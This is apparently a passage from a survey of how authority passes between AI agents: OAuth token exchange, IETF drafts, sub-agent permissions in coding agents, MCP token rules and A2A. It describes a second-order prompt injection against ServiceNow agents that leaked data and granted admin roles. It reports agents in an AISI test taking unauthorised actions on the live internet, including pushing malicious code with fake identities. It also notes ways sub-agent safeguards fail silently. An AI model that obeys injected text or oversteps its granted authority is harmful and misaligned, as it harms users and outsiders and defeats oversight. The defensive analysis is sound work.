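The original model caught 1.7 per cent of malicious sub-tasks. After further training on 190 examples of government delegation, it caught 88.3 per cent. When attackers carefully reworded their instructions, the check caught only 3 of 23 (13 per cent). Looking for contradictions is also a weak test of intent, because "email the itinerary to this address" does not contradict a request to book a flight. Patil therefore adds fixed lists of permitted operations and outputs. Together, the three checks stopped all 150 attacks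 in a benchmark of 516 scenarios.

Patil argues that no deterministic algorithm can classify the intent of unrestricted natural language without either missing some violations or rejecting some legitimate sub-tasks. Patil draws an analogy with Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide every non-trivial question about what other programs do, but admits that this is not a formal proof, since sentences are not programs. Eight ambiguous pairs of tasks and sub-tasks provide more direct support, because a checker has no agreed answer to find if two careful people disagree about whether a sub-task belongs to a request.

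### A narrow token for the wrong purpose

Even a perfect ordering would only limit which actions an agent can take. A sub-agent with a search-only token could use it to collect fares for a competitor of the booking agency, and every search would satisfy *c*₁ to *c*₄. Prakash states that AIP does not prevent such misuse, nor does it stop dishonest agents from cooperating within their scopes.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two graphs, one tracing authority from the user to the tool and the other tracing information, including where the agent got the idea for an action. A payment might be within the agent's authority and still be wrong because the instruction came from a stranger's email.

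AgentCap does part of this. Its banking policy rejects a payment unless the recipient appears in a trusted source, such as the user's request. The agent's declared purpose is less useful, because the agent supplies it and an attacker may have influenced the agent. The source check also cannot detect a bad choice among trusted values. If the user's request mentions a landlord and a plumber, the check will allow the agent to pay the plumber's bill to the landlord.

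## OAuth token exchange: naming the user and the agent in one credential

A macaroon or a Biscuit is useful only at a service that accepts it, and many web services already check OAuth tokens. OAuth, which is nearly two decades old, lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing a password. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) gives calendar access as an everyday example. A travel app that needs to read a user's calendar sends the user to the calendar company's authorization server, the system that issues the company's tokens. The user logs in and approves the access. The server then gives the app an access token with a scope such as "calendar.read", and the app presents this token with each request.

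This arrangement has one user, one app and one service. If the app needed help from a second program, it could pass its token on, but the calendar service could not then tell the two programs apart.

### Trading one token for another

In 2020 the IETF published a way to add the second program to the token, called token exchange, as RFC 8693. (RFCs are the numbered series in which IETF standards appear.) A program sends the authorization server a token it already holds and asks for a new one to use at the next service. The request can contain two tokens:

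- The **subject token** represents the party on whose behalf the program makes the request. Every request must include one.
- The **actor token** represents the party that will do the acting. It is optional.

The program can also specify the target service and the requested scope. The server checks the tokens, applies its own policy and issues the new token. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts a minute.

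The entries in a token are called claims. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, such as the user, and the "act" claim identifies the actor. The "may_act" claim names a party that is eligible to become the actor, so the server can check it before it allows an exchange. For example, a "may_act" claim in the user's token could name the booking agency's agent but not limit that agent to tickets under 300 euros, because Jones and colleagues allow only information about the party's identity inside the claim.

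If the request includes both tokens, the server can issue a composite token that names the user and the agent. This is called delegation. A request with only a subject token is for impersonation, and the new token names only the user. The server decides whether to issue a composite token, so the airline may never learn that an agent was involved, even if the agent was willing to identify itself.

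### The token for the flight

Suppose that the user, the agency and the airline all trust one authorization server. The chain in the flight example could then form like this:

1. The user logs in and allows the user's agent to book flights. The server gives that agent a token with the user as "sub".
2. The user's agent exchanges this token, together with an actor token of its own, for one that it can use at the agency. The new token names the user's agent under "act".
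3. The agency's agent needs to call the airline. It sends the server the token it has just received as the subject token, and adds its own actor token. The server returns a token for the airline.

The last token would contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "authorization-server",
  "aud": "airline-booking",
  "exp": 1796428860,
  "scope": "flights.book",
  "sub": "user",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-of-agency",
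    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-of-user"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the service the token is for and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The outer "act" names the current actor, the agency's agent, and the inner one names the previous actor. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest agent in the innermost. If every step used impersonation, the token would end after the line that names the user.

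If the token is a bearer token, the name under "act" does not prove that the agent presented it. Anyone who steals the token can use it, and the airline's log will still show the agency's agent. Jones and colleagues leave the choice of token type to each deployment. They also let a server accept exchange requests from unidentified programs, but warn that a thief could then trade one stolen token for others.

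An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key, so the agency's agent would also have to prove that it holds the key. On 14 September 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group discussed an alternative that uses signed web requests.

### A history that cannot affect the decision

The airline must base its decision on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Jones and colleagues write that earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". Suppose the airline has learned that criminals control the user's agent. It can see that agent's name in the inner "act", but it cannot refuse the booking for that reason if it follows the standard. The airline would have to reject the user or the agency's agent, or persuade the authorization server to stop issuing such tokens.

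Under this rule, the airline has to assess only one agent and can ignore unfamiliar names further down. But it can't base access on the whole combination of parties behind a request, which an access list could name in the 1992 design by Lampson and colleagues.

The nested claims also contain no scope. Jones and colleagues allow only identity claims in "act", which also rules out expiry times, so the token shows the scope that the agency's agent ended up with but not the scopes held at earlier steps. If the user's agent had permission only to search, and the server gave the agency's agent permission to book, the final token would look exactly like the one above.

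The standard does not forbid such an exchange, because it sets no general rule that scope must shrink. Jones and colleagues mention that a new token might have a narrower scope, and they suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse. A server that grants a different scope from the one requested must tell the program that asked, but it need not tell the user. Unlike a macaroon's scope, which can only shrink, a token's scope can also grow by accident, because a request that names two scopes and two services asks for both scopes at both services.

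Revocation has a similar gap because an exchange is a one-time event that does not closely link the old token to the new one. If the user revokes the first token, the airline's token may keep working until it expires, unless the companies have built their own way to notify each other. This hardly matters with a one-minute token, but some exchanges also produce a refresh token, which lets a program keep getting new access after the original credential has expired.

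In the flight example, the token would pass every check and the user would still have a 2,400-euro ticket, because the scope "flights.book" doesn't limit the price. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests can carry more detailed permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, presents it as a response to scopes that are too coarse. The token could then include a 300-euro limit, if the server and the airline agree on how to write it.

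### The case for building on OAuth

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, for extending OAuth to cover AI agents. Services could then start using authenticated delegation without replacing their existing infrastructure. The proposal relies on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that handles logins and includes an ID token with information about the human user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests extending this idea to agents. An agent would have its own credentials, and a delegation token would show that a particular user had authorized it.

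The paper also suggests using an existing system for managing access from one place. A user with a travel agent, a shopping agent and an email agent could set a policy once, and the authorization server would pass it on to all three.

People rarely think in scopes, so South and colleagues would let users state permissions in ordinary language and have software translate them into precise rules. "Book me a cheap flight to Rome" might become permission to buy one economy ticket to Rome for at most 300 euros. They want the translation to be transparent so that users can correct details such as the price limit. As with Progent's automatically written policies, the difficulty is getting the rules right for steps the user never mentioned.

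*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper whose first author is also South, points out that agents operating a browser or a whole computer bypass the authorization controls on APIs. If the user's agent logs in to the airline's website with the user's password, no authorization server issues a delegation token. The white paper also notes that one agent can alternate between acting for a user and acting independently. An agent that books a flight on request and then changes the hotel unprompted would need some way to mark the second action as its own.

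A more basic criticism is that OAuth's design assumes human users. According to *AI Identity*, companies that apply it to agents without modification end up with impersonation or with permanent credentials that grant far too much access. The survey also describes token vaults, which keep the real credentials and give agents only a reference to them, so agents cannot leak the credentials themselves. The criticism applies to OAuth as it stands, though, and South and colleagues want to modify it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a fuller set of additions, including standard ways to describe an agent, check evidence about its software and validate a delegation chain.

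### Repairs under discussion

Several proposals to fill these gaps were before the IETF in 2026. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. A working group can adopt a draft, which makes it the group's project but not a standard. Flanagan cautions that discussion of a draft in the OAuth group does not mean the group has accepted it.

Identity chaining covers the case where the parties do not all trust one authorization server. The agency's agent would ask its own server for a signed statement addressed to the airline's server. The airline's server would check the statement and issue a token for use at the airline. Either server can add, change or remove claims, and the draft does not define how to represent the result. The airline may therefore receive the user's identity without a usable record of the agents in between.

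**Transaction tokens** carry details of an authorization through a series of services. NIST describes them as a way to help ensure that authority narrows as it passes from one service to the next.

**Delegation chains** would add the information missing from "act". Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that "act" records no limits for each step and that the authorization server writes it alone, without proof from the agents it names. They propose a second claim, "delegation_chain", with a record for each handover from one agent to another. The process has up to four steps:

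1. The agent that wants to delegate proposes a recipient and a scope.
2. If the server wants the user's consent, the agent sends the user to a page to review and approve the handover.
3. The server checks the request and signs the record.
4. The server puts the record into the token for the next agent.

In the flight example, the airline's token would record the handover from the user's agent to the agency's agent. The record could include the scope "flights.book", the summary "one economy ticket, at most 300 euros" and signatures from the server and the user's agent. If the agency's agent then bought business class, the record would show that the user's agent had relayed the limits, so the user could take the complaint to the agency.

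The summary is only for people to read, so the record would need a machine-readable policy for software to enforce the limit. Liu and colleagues require each scope or policy to be no broader than the one before it, but they leave the policy language and the method of comparison to whoever builds the system. Comparing policies is the ordering problem again, and it is hardest for policies with many conditions.

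Much of the record is optional. The server's signature is required, but the delegating agent's is only recommended, and without it the record is still only the server's assertion. The scope and the policy can both be omitted too. The last token then shows only the final scope, so nobody can use it to check whether the scope narrowed at earlier steps.

The signatures also do not cover the previous record. An optional reference to the user's original consent can show that two records belong to the same job. Without it, a dishonest server could combine genuine records from two jobs into a chain that no user approved. The draft covers only linear chains, so it does not apply where two agents' requests meet at a third.

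Requests for user consent could become a nuisance. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user for consent when an agent delegates to a new agent for the first time, when the operation is risky or when it crosses into another organisation's systems. A job with many newly created sub-agents could trigger the first condition repeatedly. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading, much as users do when attackers wear them down with repeated login prompts. The signed record would then show consent that the user gave without considering the request.

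**Actor chains** record who took part. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the 2020 standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain from one exchange to the next. They define six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a service sees and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified.

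*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is meant to make the same "act" claim work across several kinds of token and show what type of entity the actor is. A working copy of the profile separates three identities that services can easily confuse: the registered software, the principal who gives the authority and the actor who uses it.

The IETF's **WIMSE** group works on identity for workloads, meaning programs that run across several systems. For AI agents, the group is asking what an identifier refers to. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants at a joint session with the OAuth group in San Francisco discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If the agency runs a thousand copies of its agent, an investigator can learn from the identifier "agent-of-agency" which company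 to call but not which copy bought the ticket. The choice between identifying the software and identifying the copy is more pressing for a sub-agent that exists for a few seconds. In April 2026, *AI Identity* judged a related IETF draft called AIMS to be at an early stage and found no widely deployed token format with a verifiable delegation chain.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Identity chaining | Draft adopted by the OAuth working group |
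| Transaction tokens | Draft adopted by the OAuth working group |
| Liu and colleagues | Individual draft, expires 8 December 2026 unless renewed |
| Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 unless renewed |
| McGuinness | Individual draft, April version due to expire 1 November 2026 |
| Nagabhushanaradhya | One author's proposal to extend OpenID Connect |

More detailed chains also reveal more about the user. Flanagan imagines a traveller who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs to know some of this, but no single company needs all of it. A service can often check that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. Jones and colleagues advise putting only the necessary data into tokens, and they allow the user to be anonymous or pseudonymous. An investigator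 would then need another record to connect the pseudonym to a person, and whoever keeps that record could also use it to track the user across services.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has so far published a concept paper and blog posts rather than a standard for agents. On 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to software agents, and invited comments until 2 April.

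In the August post, which drew on those comments, NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates them. It argues that organisations can already issue short-lived tokens with a narrow scope for a particular service. Many of the problems it describes are familiar, such as shared passwords and permanent keys left in configuration files. Consumer services have a harder task than companies with their own agents, because an airline, for example, has little control over which agent a customer uses. NIST concludes that the secure method must also be easy, or people will keep giving agents their passwords.

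That post promised principles for designing agent identity systems. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth and three colleagues (2026), presented them on 27 October. The project also plans an online collection of resources and formal NIST publications.

### Extend OAuth or start again

NIST and South and colleagues favour extending what exists, but some readers who commented on NIST's August post disagreed. One, from the company Hushmesh, argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including its staff, key management and servers. When agents from several organisations work together, each service relies on all of them. Hushmesh wants a new architecture in which other parties can verify these dependencies cryptographically. It has worked on the problem for years and has an interest in the answer, but the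 flight example does have this weakness. Even if the airline verifies its server's signature, it still depends on how carefully the agency's server checked the agents before it.

SpruceID, a digital identity company, asked NIST to compare the security, scalability and running costs of OAuth delegation with those of credentials that themselves grant a capability. SpruceID too has a commercial interest, but this comparison would be more informative than another proposal.

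If an authorization server takes part in every handover, the user has one place to set rules and revoke access, and an investigator has one place to look. But the server has to be online and trustworthy, and the companies in a chain have to arrange for their servers to trust each other. Biscuits need no server at a handover, which suits short-lived sub-agents, but the issuer may not know those sub-agents exist.

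Compatibility also has a drawback, because a service normally ignores claims it does not recognise. If the agency sends a token with a "delegation_chain" to an airline that has not updated its software, the airline will accept the token and ignore a 300-euro limit in the policy. The old software would reject a completely new format, which would avoid this silent failure, but the user could not book anything until the airline upgraded. The airline would have little reason to upgrade before many customers had such agents.

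The two approaches can be partly combined. Jones and colleagues deliberately left the format of the exchanged tokens open, so an authorization server could check the user and the first agent in the usual way and then issue a Biscuit. The agents could then narrow it themselves. The airline would still need software that understands Biscuits.

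## How current agent products pass permissions to sub-agents

An authorization server can detect a handover only if an agent requests a token from it. Many handovers involve no token request, because an agent starts another one inside the same product and the product's settings determine what the new agent can do. This is now common in coding agents. Willison (2026), a software developer, listed seven coding tools whose documentation covers sub-agents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

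Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* sets out the rules for sub-agents in its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Subagents* does the same for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also has two services for developers who build their own agents. The Responses API offers sub-agents as a beta feature, and the Agents API manages whole sessions. These products change quickly, so the table gives the date of the documentation used for each column.

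| | Claude Code | Codex | Responses API | Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | 23 November 2026 | 17 June 2026 | 22 November 2026 | 27 October 2026 |
| What does a sub-agent inherit? | Most tools and the permission rules | The sandbox policy and most other settings | Every tool in the request | MCP tools with their credentials, web search settings, files and command-line tools |
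| Can it have less? | Yes, by tool, by server or with a script | Yes, for example read-only access | No separate tool list | Functions in the developer's own program are always off limits; no other limits described |
| Can it start others? | Yes, down to three layers | Not by default | Yes, with no fixed depth limit | Not specified |
| Who approves actions? | The user, in the main session | The user; if nobody can answer, the action fails | The developer's program, for functions it runs | Not specified |
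| Whose identity do outside services see? | The main session's connection, where the agents share one | Depends on the MCP settings, which it inherits by default | Depends on the developer's program, for functions it runs | That of the inherited credentials |
| What does the record contain? | A transcript for each sub-agent, kept for 30 days by default | A thread for each sub-agent, with encrypted instructions for some models | Actions, senders and recipients, with encrypted messages | Coordination events, some message text and saved histories |

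### What passes down by default

In all four systems, a sub-agent starts with many of the permissions of the agent above it. This saves users from having to predict what each sub-task will need, which Progent's automatically written policies often got wrong. The risk depends on how many permissions the first agent has, and Codex starts with fairly few. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and on a user's own computer Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that typically limits it to the current project's files. Even a sub-agent that inherits all of these default permissions can't send anything over the internet.

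The Responses API leaves it to the developer to limit which tools each sub-agent can use. OpenAI automatically tells every agent in the group that they all "have access to the same set of tools". If a developer's request includes one function that looks up proposals and another that sends email, a sub-agent whose only job is to compare two proposals can also ask to send an email. The developer's own program runs these functions, and OpenAI labels output with the name of the agent that produced it, so the developer can write a check that refuses email requests from any agent but the main one.

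In the Agents API, sub-agents cannot use such functions. They inherit the session's MCP tools and the credentials for them. They also share one set of files with the main agent, so if one agent damages a file, the others have no separate copy. OpenAI warns that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes.

Claude Code removes a few tools from every sub-agent, including the one for asking the user questions. A sub-agent that finds its task unclear therefore has to guess or report back to the agent that started it.

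The user's instructions pass down less reliably than the tools. A Claude Code sub-agent normally starts without the conversation so far and works from a task description that the main agent writes. The exception is a "fork", which receives the entire conversation. Other sub-agents usually also get the project's standing instructions, but two built-in research sub-agents do not. If a rule such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory" has to reach a sub-agent, Anthropic advises the user to restate it when asking for the delegation. Otherwise, a sub-agent that isn't a fork can automatically get the ability to change files without being told about a limit the user typed ten minutes earlier. The same problem occurs in the flight example when the agency receives a card number without the 300-euro limit.

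### Giving a sub-agent less

Users of Claude Code can write a file for each kind of sub-agent that lists the tools it may or may not use. The control is coarse. Bash, for instance, is a single tool that runs almost any command on the computer. If a user tries to deny a sub-agent only `git push`, the Bash command that publishes code, Claude Code removes the sub-agent's access to Bash altogether. A rule in the general settings can block just that command, but it also applies to the main agent.

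Removing a tool from a sub-agent doesn't always remove the ability that tool provided. Anthropic's example "safe-researcher" can read files, search them and use Bash, and Anthropic states that it cannot write files. It lacks the file-writing tools, but Bash commands can create and overwrite files, so the user still depends on permission prompts or a sandbox to prevent writes. The read-only mode in Codex instead restricts the sandbox itself.

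In Claude Code, a script can inspect each command before it runs, which allows narrower limits than a list of tools can express. In one example, a sub-agent may query a database but not change it, so the script blocks any command that contains a word such as INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE. This limit applies only to that sub-agent.

Some of these limits can fail without an obvious warning:

- If the user misspells the name of a setting in a sub-agent's file, Claude Code ignores that line. A misspelled list of forbidden tools therefore forbids nothing.
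- If the script lacks permission to run on macOS or Linux, it fails and the command goes ahead.
- If the user has not yet marked a project folder as trusted, Claude Code skips the scripts in that project's sub-agent files but still runs the sub-agents.

The last rule is sensible because a script in a stranger's project could itself be malicious. But it also means that a sub-agent can run without the safeguard meant to restrain it. With a macaroon, by contrast, a service refuses any request whose restrictions it cannot check.

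A main agent's setting can also override a sub-agent's stricter one. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically and another that skips permission prompts. If the main agent is in either mode, its sub-agents run in it too, even if their own files specify a stricter one. Codex likewise reapplies the user's choices from the session to sub-agents, even when a sub-agent's file sets different defaults. Those choices include `--yolo`, which turns off Codex's usual protections. In Claude Code, at least, the sub-agents' separate tool lists still apply.

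### Sub-agents with more authority than their parents

Bhushan, who designs authorization systems for companies, argues in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026) that a sub-agent should never get more authority than the agent above it had. Claude Code does not follow this principle strictly. A user can connect a sub-agent to an MCP server that the main agent cannot reach. If the main agent has to ask before each file edit, a sub-agent's file can allow the sub-agent to edit without asking, but the file cannot switch off permission prompts entirely unless the main agent has done so.

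The extra authority comes from whoever wrote the sub-agent's file, not from the main agent. This can be sensible, since a main agent that reads web pages does not need direct access to the customer database if a specialist sub-agent can look up the occasional record. But the main agent can ask the specialist to use its tools, so anyone who manipulates the main agent may reach the database indirectly. An investigator who looked only at the main agent's tool list would conclude that it could not reach the data.

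Anthropic restricts who can grant authority in this way. Claude Code ignores the relevant settings in sub-agents that come from plugins (add-on packages). It also does not connect to MCP servers defined in a project's sub-agent file until the user trusts the project's folder.

The limits are harder to follow when sub-agents can start their own sub-agents. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation and up to 20 running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. Anthropic advises users not to give the tool for starting sub-agents to a reviewer that should stay read-only. Otherwise the reviewer could presumably start a sub-agent with the editing tools it lacks. A user can restrict a main agent to starting only the sub-agents on a list, such as "worker" and "researcher", but Claude Code ignores such a list in a sub-agent's own file.

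Codex allows only one layer of sub-agents by default because, according to OpenAI, deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated delegation, with higher costs and less predictable results. The Responses API has no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of sub-agents, but by default only three can be active at once. Developers can tell the main agent not to start sub-agents unless the user asks, but the model may not follow that instruction, so turning the feature off is more reliable.

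In early June 2026, Codex still started sub-agents only at the user's explicit request. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the version released on 22 June added a "proactive" mode, in which Codex may delegate on its own. The sandbox and the limits on depth and number still apply in that mode. But the first question in any trace is who asked for what, and the answer changes in this mode because the user may have asked for a result without asking for any delegation.

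### Who gives approval

When a Claude Code sub-agent working in the background needs permission, a prompt naming the sub-agent appears in the main session. The user can refuse that one action without stopping the sub-agent. If the user chooses an answer that lasts for the rest of the session, it applies to every agent in the session, including the main one. For example, if the user allows a test-running sub-agent to use a command for the session, all the other agents can use it too, even if the user was thinking only of the tests.

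In Claude Code, a message from another agent never counts as the user's approval and cannot change a sub-agent's permission settings. Each sub-agent's report arrives under a header stating that any claim of approval in it carries no authority from the user. This guards against invented approvals like the one in the EAIR experiments. The main agent might still believe a false claim, but the permission system would ask the user if the action required a prompt.

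Codex shows the user which sub-agent is requesting approval and lets them open its thread before deciding. If nobody is available to answer, as in an automated overnight run, the action fails and the parent agent receives an error. This default is safe, but it may cause an overnight job to stop early.

Approval can come from someone other than the user, or from software. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes how developers using its Agent SDK, the toolkit behind custom Claude agents, can send any request that the rules do not settle to a function in their own program. For its internal use of Codex, OpenAI turns on an automatic reviewer for approvals and requires separate approval for unfamiliar internet addresses. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) checks a sub-agent's actions and then its final report. Automatic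 checks of this kind can miss an agent that oversteps when the authorization is ambiguous.

Claude Code gives users a simple way to revoke a sub-agent's authority. If a user stops a sub-agent, the main agent cannot restart it by sending it a message, although it can restart one that it stopped itself. The user's decision to stop a sub-agent therefore carries more weight than the main agent's.

### The Model Context Protocol and the user's token

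Agents reach many outside services through MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's software is the client and connects to a server that offers tools, such as a search of a company's support tickets. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Authorization is optional in MCP. For servers that clients reach over the web and that do use it, the June 2025 version of the specification builds on OAuth and sets three main rules:

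1. When the client requests a token, it must state which server the token is for.
2. The server must check that a token names it as the intended recipient and reject any other.
3. The server must not pass the client's token on to another service. If it needs to call one, it must get a separate token for that service.

Suppose the booking agency runs an MCP server, and the user's agent connects to it with a token for the agency. To buy the seat, the agency's server has to call the airline. If it forwarded the token it had received and the airline accepted it, the airline might record the purchase as a direct request from the user's agent, with no sign of the agency. A dishonest hotel site could also try a token it had received from the user's agent at the airline, since the airline would be accepting tokens meant for other companies. The ban prevents both problems because the agency has to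 use its own token to call the airline.

The ban does not determine what the new token contains, or require it to grant narrower permissions than the old one. The agency could use token exchange to get a token that names the user and both agents. It could also log in to the airline with its ordinary company account, which would satisfy the ban but leave the user out of the airline's records. The agency's server would then use its own authority on a customer's behalf, as Tymshare's compiler did with the billing file, and would have to check for itself what this customer may do.

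The ban also applies only to servers, so it doesn't affect sharing within a client. When a Claude Code sub-agent uses an MCP server from the main session, it shares the main agent's connection. In the Agents API, sub-agents inherit the credentials. The server probably cannot distinguish a sub-agent's requests from the main agent's. In OAuth terms, the sub-agents impersonate the agent above them, and only the product's own records can show which agent made a request.

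### What the records contain

Claude Code stores a separate transcript for each sub-agent as a file on the user's computer. By default it deletes these files after 30 days, much sooner than the six months that the EU AI Act will require for logs of high-risk systems. Until then, an investigator can read which tools a sub-agent used and what those tools returned. An outsider has reason to be cautious about relying on the transcripts, though, because the user can edit or delete them.

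Since early June 2026, OpenAI's Codex has encrypted the instructions that its main agent gives sub-agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. Developers who open the session history see an unreadable string instead of the task description, and one bug report asked OpenAI to keep a readable copy on the user's computer. When the article was published, two of the three GPT-5.6 models required the encryption and the smallest did not. OpenAI had not explained the change. Some developers suspected that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training models on the messages, while The Decoder considered privacy an equally plausible reason.

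The Responses API still encrypted messages between agents in November. Its records show that the main agent created a sub-agent called `/root/reviewer` and that the reviewer created `/root/reviewer/tester`. They also show who sent each message to whom. If the tester then deletes the wrong file, the developer can follow the chain of delegation but cannot read whether the reviewer asked for the deletion, which would be the most useful information for assigning fault.

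The Agents API records more of the content, including the text of messages between agents when available. A developer can look up which sub-agent ran a given command and inspect that sub-agent's saved history. OpenAI cautions that the live event stream is not a full transcript, and that a record of a completed "create" action does not mean the sub-agent finished its task.

None of the four guides describes a record of what authority each agent held at the time of a handover. An investigator would have to reconstruct it from the settings, which may have changed since. Claude Code, for example, picks up an edited sub-agent file within seconds and uses the new version for the next delegation. Anthropic recommends keeping a project's sub-agent files in version control so that teams can share and improve them. The dated history of each file would also help establish which limits were in force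 on a given day.

### How ServiceNow's assistants could recruit each other

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for IT support and other internal work. Its AI platform, Now Assist, includes agents that can find and call one another even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that someone with very limited access could exploit this. Aaron Costello, who led the research, used second-order prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions that an agent reads while working for someone else.

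Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in one of the user's tickets. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, the agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into it, where the ordinary user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user an administrator's role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address.

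Three default settings made this possible:

- The language models that customers could choose for Now Assist, including the default one, supported discovery of other agents.
- Agents in the same channel automatically joined the same team, and members of a team could call each other.
- Each newly published agent was discoverable by the others.

By default, the agents also ran with the rights of the user who started the session, so the ordinary user's restrictions made no difference once the administrator's agent had read the ticket. The administrator had permission to read the confidential ticket and to update the other one, so each step passed its access check.

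This is a harder case than Tymshare's compiler. Under the 1992 logic of Lampson and colleagues, the request would have come from "record agent for administrator", and an access list could properly have included that party. The request carried the right identity, but a stranger had prompted it. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem in which an agent acts on text from a tool with the human user's authority. An agent needs permission to read support tickets, and other people can write in them. To catch the attack, the system would have to check where an instruction came from as well as whose rights the agent was using.

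ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello also told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow's customers control the settings, so the problem is left to them. But AppOmni also found that most users, and even administrators, did not know about the components that find agents and assign them work. It is hard to say that a customer authorized one agent to recruit another if nobody there knew that it could.

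AppOmni recommended four changes:

- Run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, so that a person confirms each action.
- Leave off the setting that can make all of an agent's tools run without supervision. It is off by default.
- Put agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs.
- Monitor what agents do, and compare the tools they use with the task they started from.

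Supervision would have given the administrator a chance to notice that summarising one ticket should not involve changing it, but only if the administrator read the prompt carefully. Separate teams don't depend on anyone's attention, since an agent that summarises tickets could not have reached one that edits them. However, they limit which agents can take part but not what each may do for a particular request, so an attacker could still misuse whatever the remaining agents can do. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, reports that ServiceNow also has a setting that defines which data an agent can use once someone has called it. This setting is closer to attenuation, because it could keep an agent away from confidential tickets even when an administrator is using it.

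The finding comes from tests that AppOmni arranged, and the AI Agent Index classifies it as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni also had a product to sell, a monitoring tool for ServiceNow's agents that it announced on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025). But most of its recommendations are changes to ServiceNow's own settings and need no extra product.

### Internet access and what it was for

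The agents in the ServiceNow tests used permissions that the administrator really had. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw agents use an ability for purposes that nobody had authorized. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their sandbox, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched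 off the developers' filters against misuse and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Bhushan calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The later agents gained new abilities this way without any delegation that a token or a permission prompt could have recorded. AISI cautions that there were few events and that it cannot be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. It now plans to monitor such tests as they run and to require a reason each time it gives agents internet access.

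## A hospital claim passed between four agents: an experiment

A coding agent and its sub-agents run inside one product, so one company's settings and records cover all of them. Agents from different organisations need a common way to ask each other for work. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A a year after its launch, and that insurance was among the industries using it. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant with the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

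### What A2A standardises

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card is a file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A Message carries text or data. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history, and an Artifact is what the task produces. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so a caller can follow the state of its task but cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

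An agent can sign its card, but as Ghumare points out, the caller must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key.

A2A standardises much less about permission. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, an agent can pause a task to ask for authorization, and the request can travel back up the chain until it reaches a person. But the protocol does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents. A request also has no field for the operation the caller wants. The receiving agent has to work that out from the text, so an access rule has no named action to check at that point.

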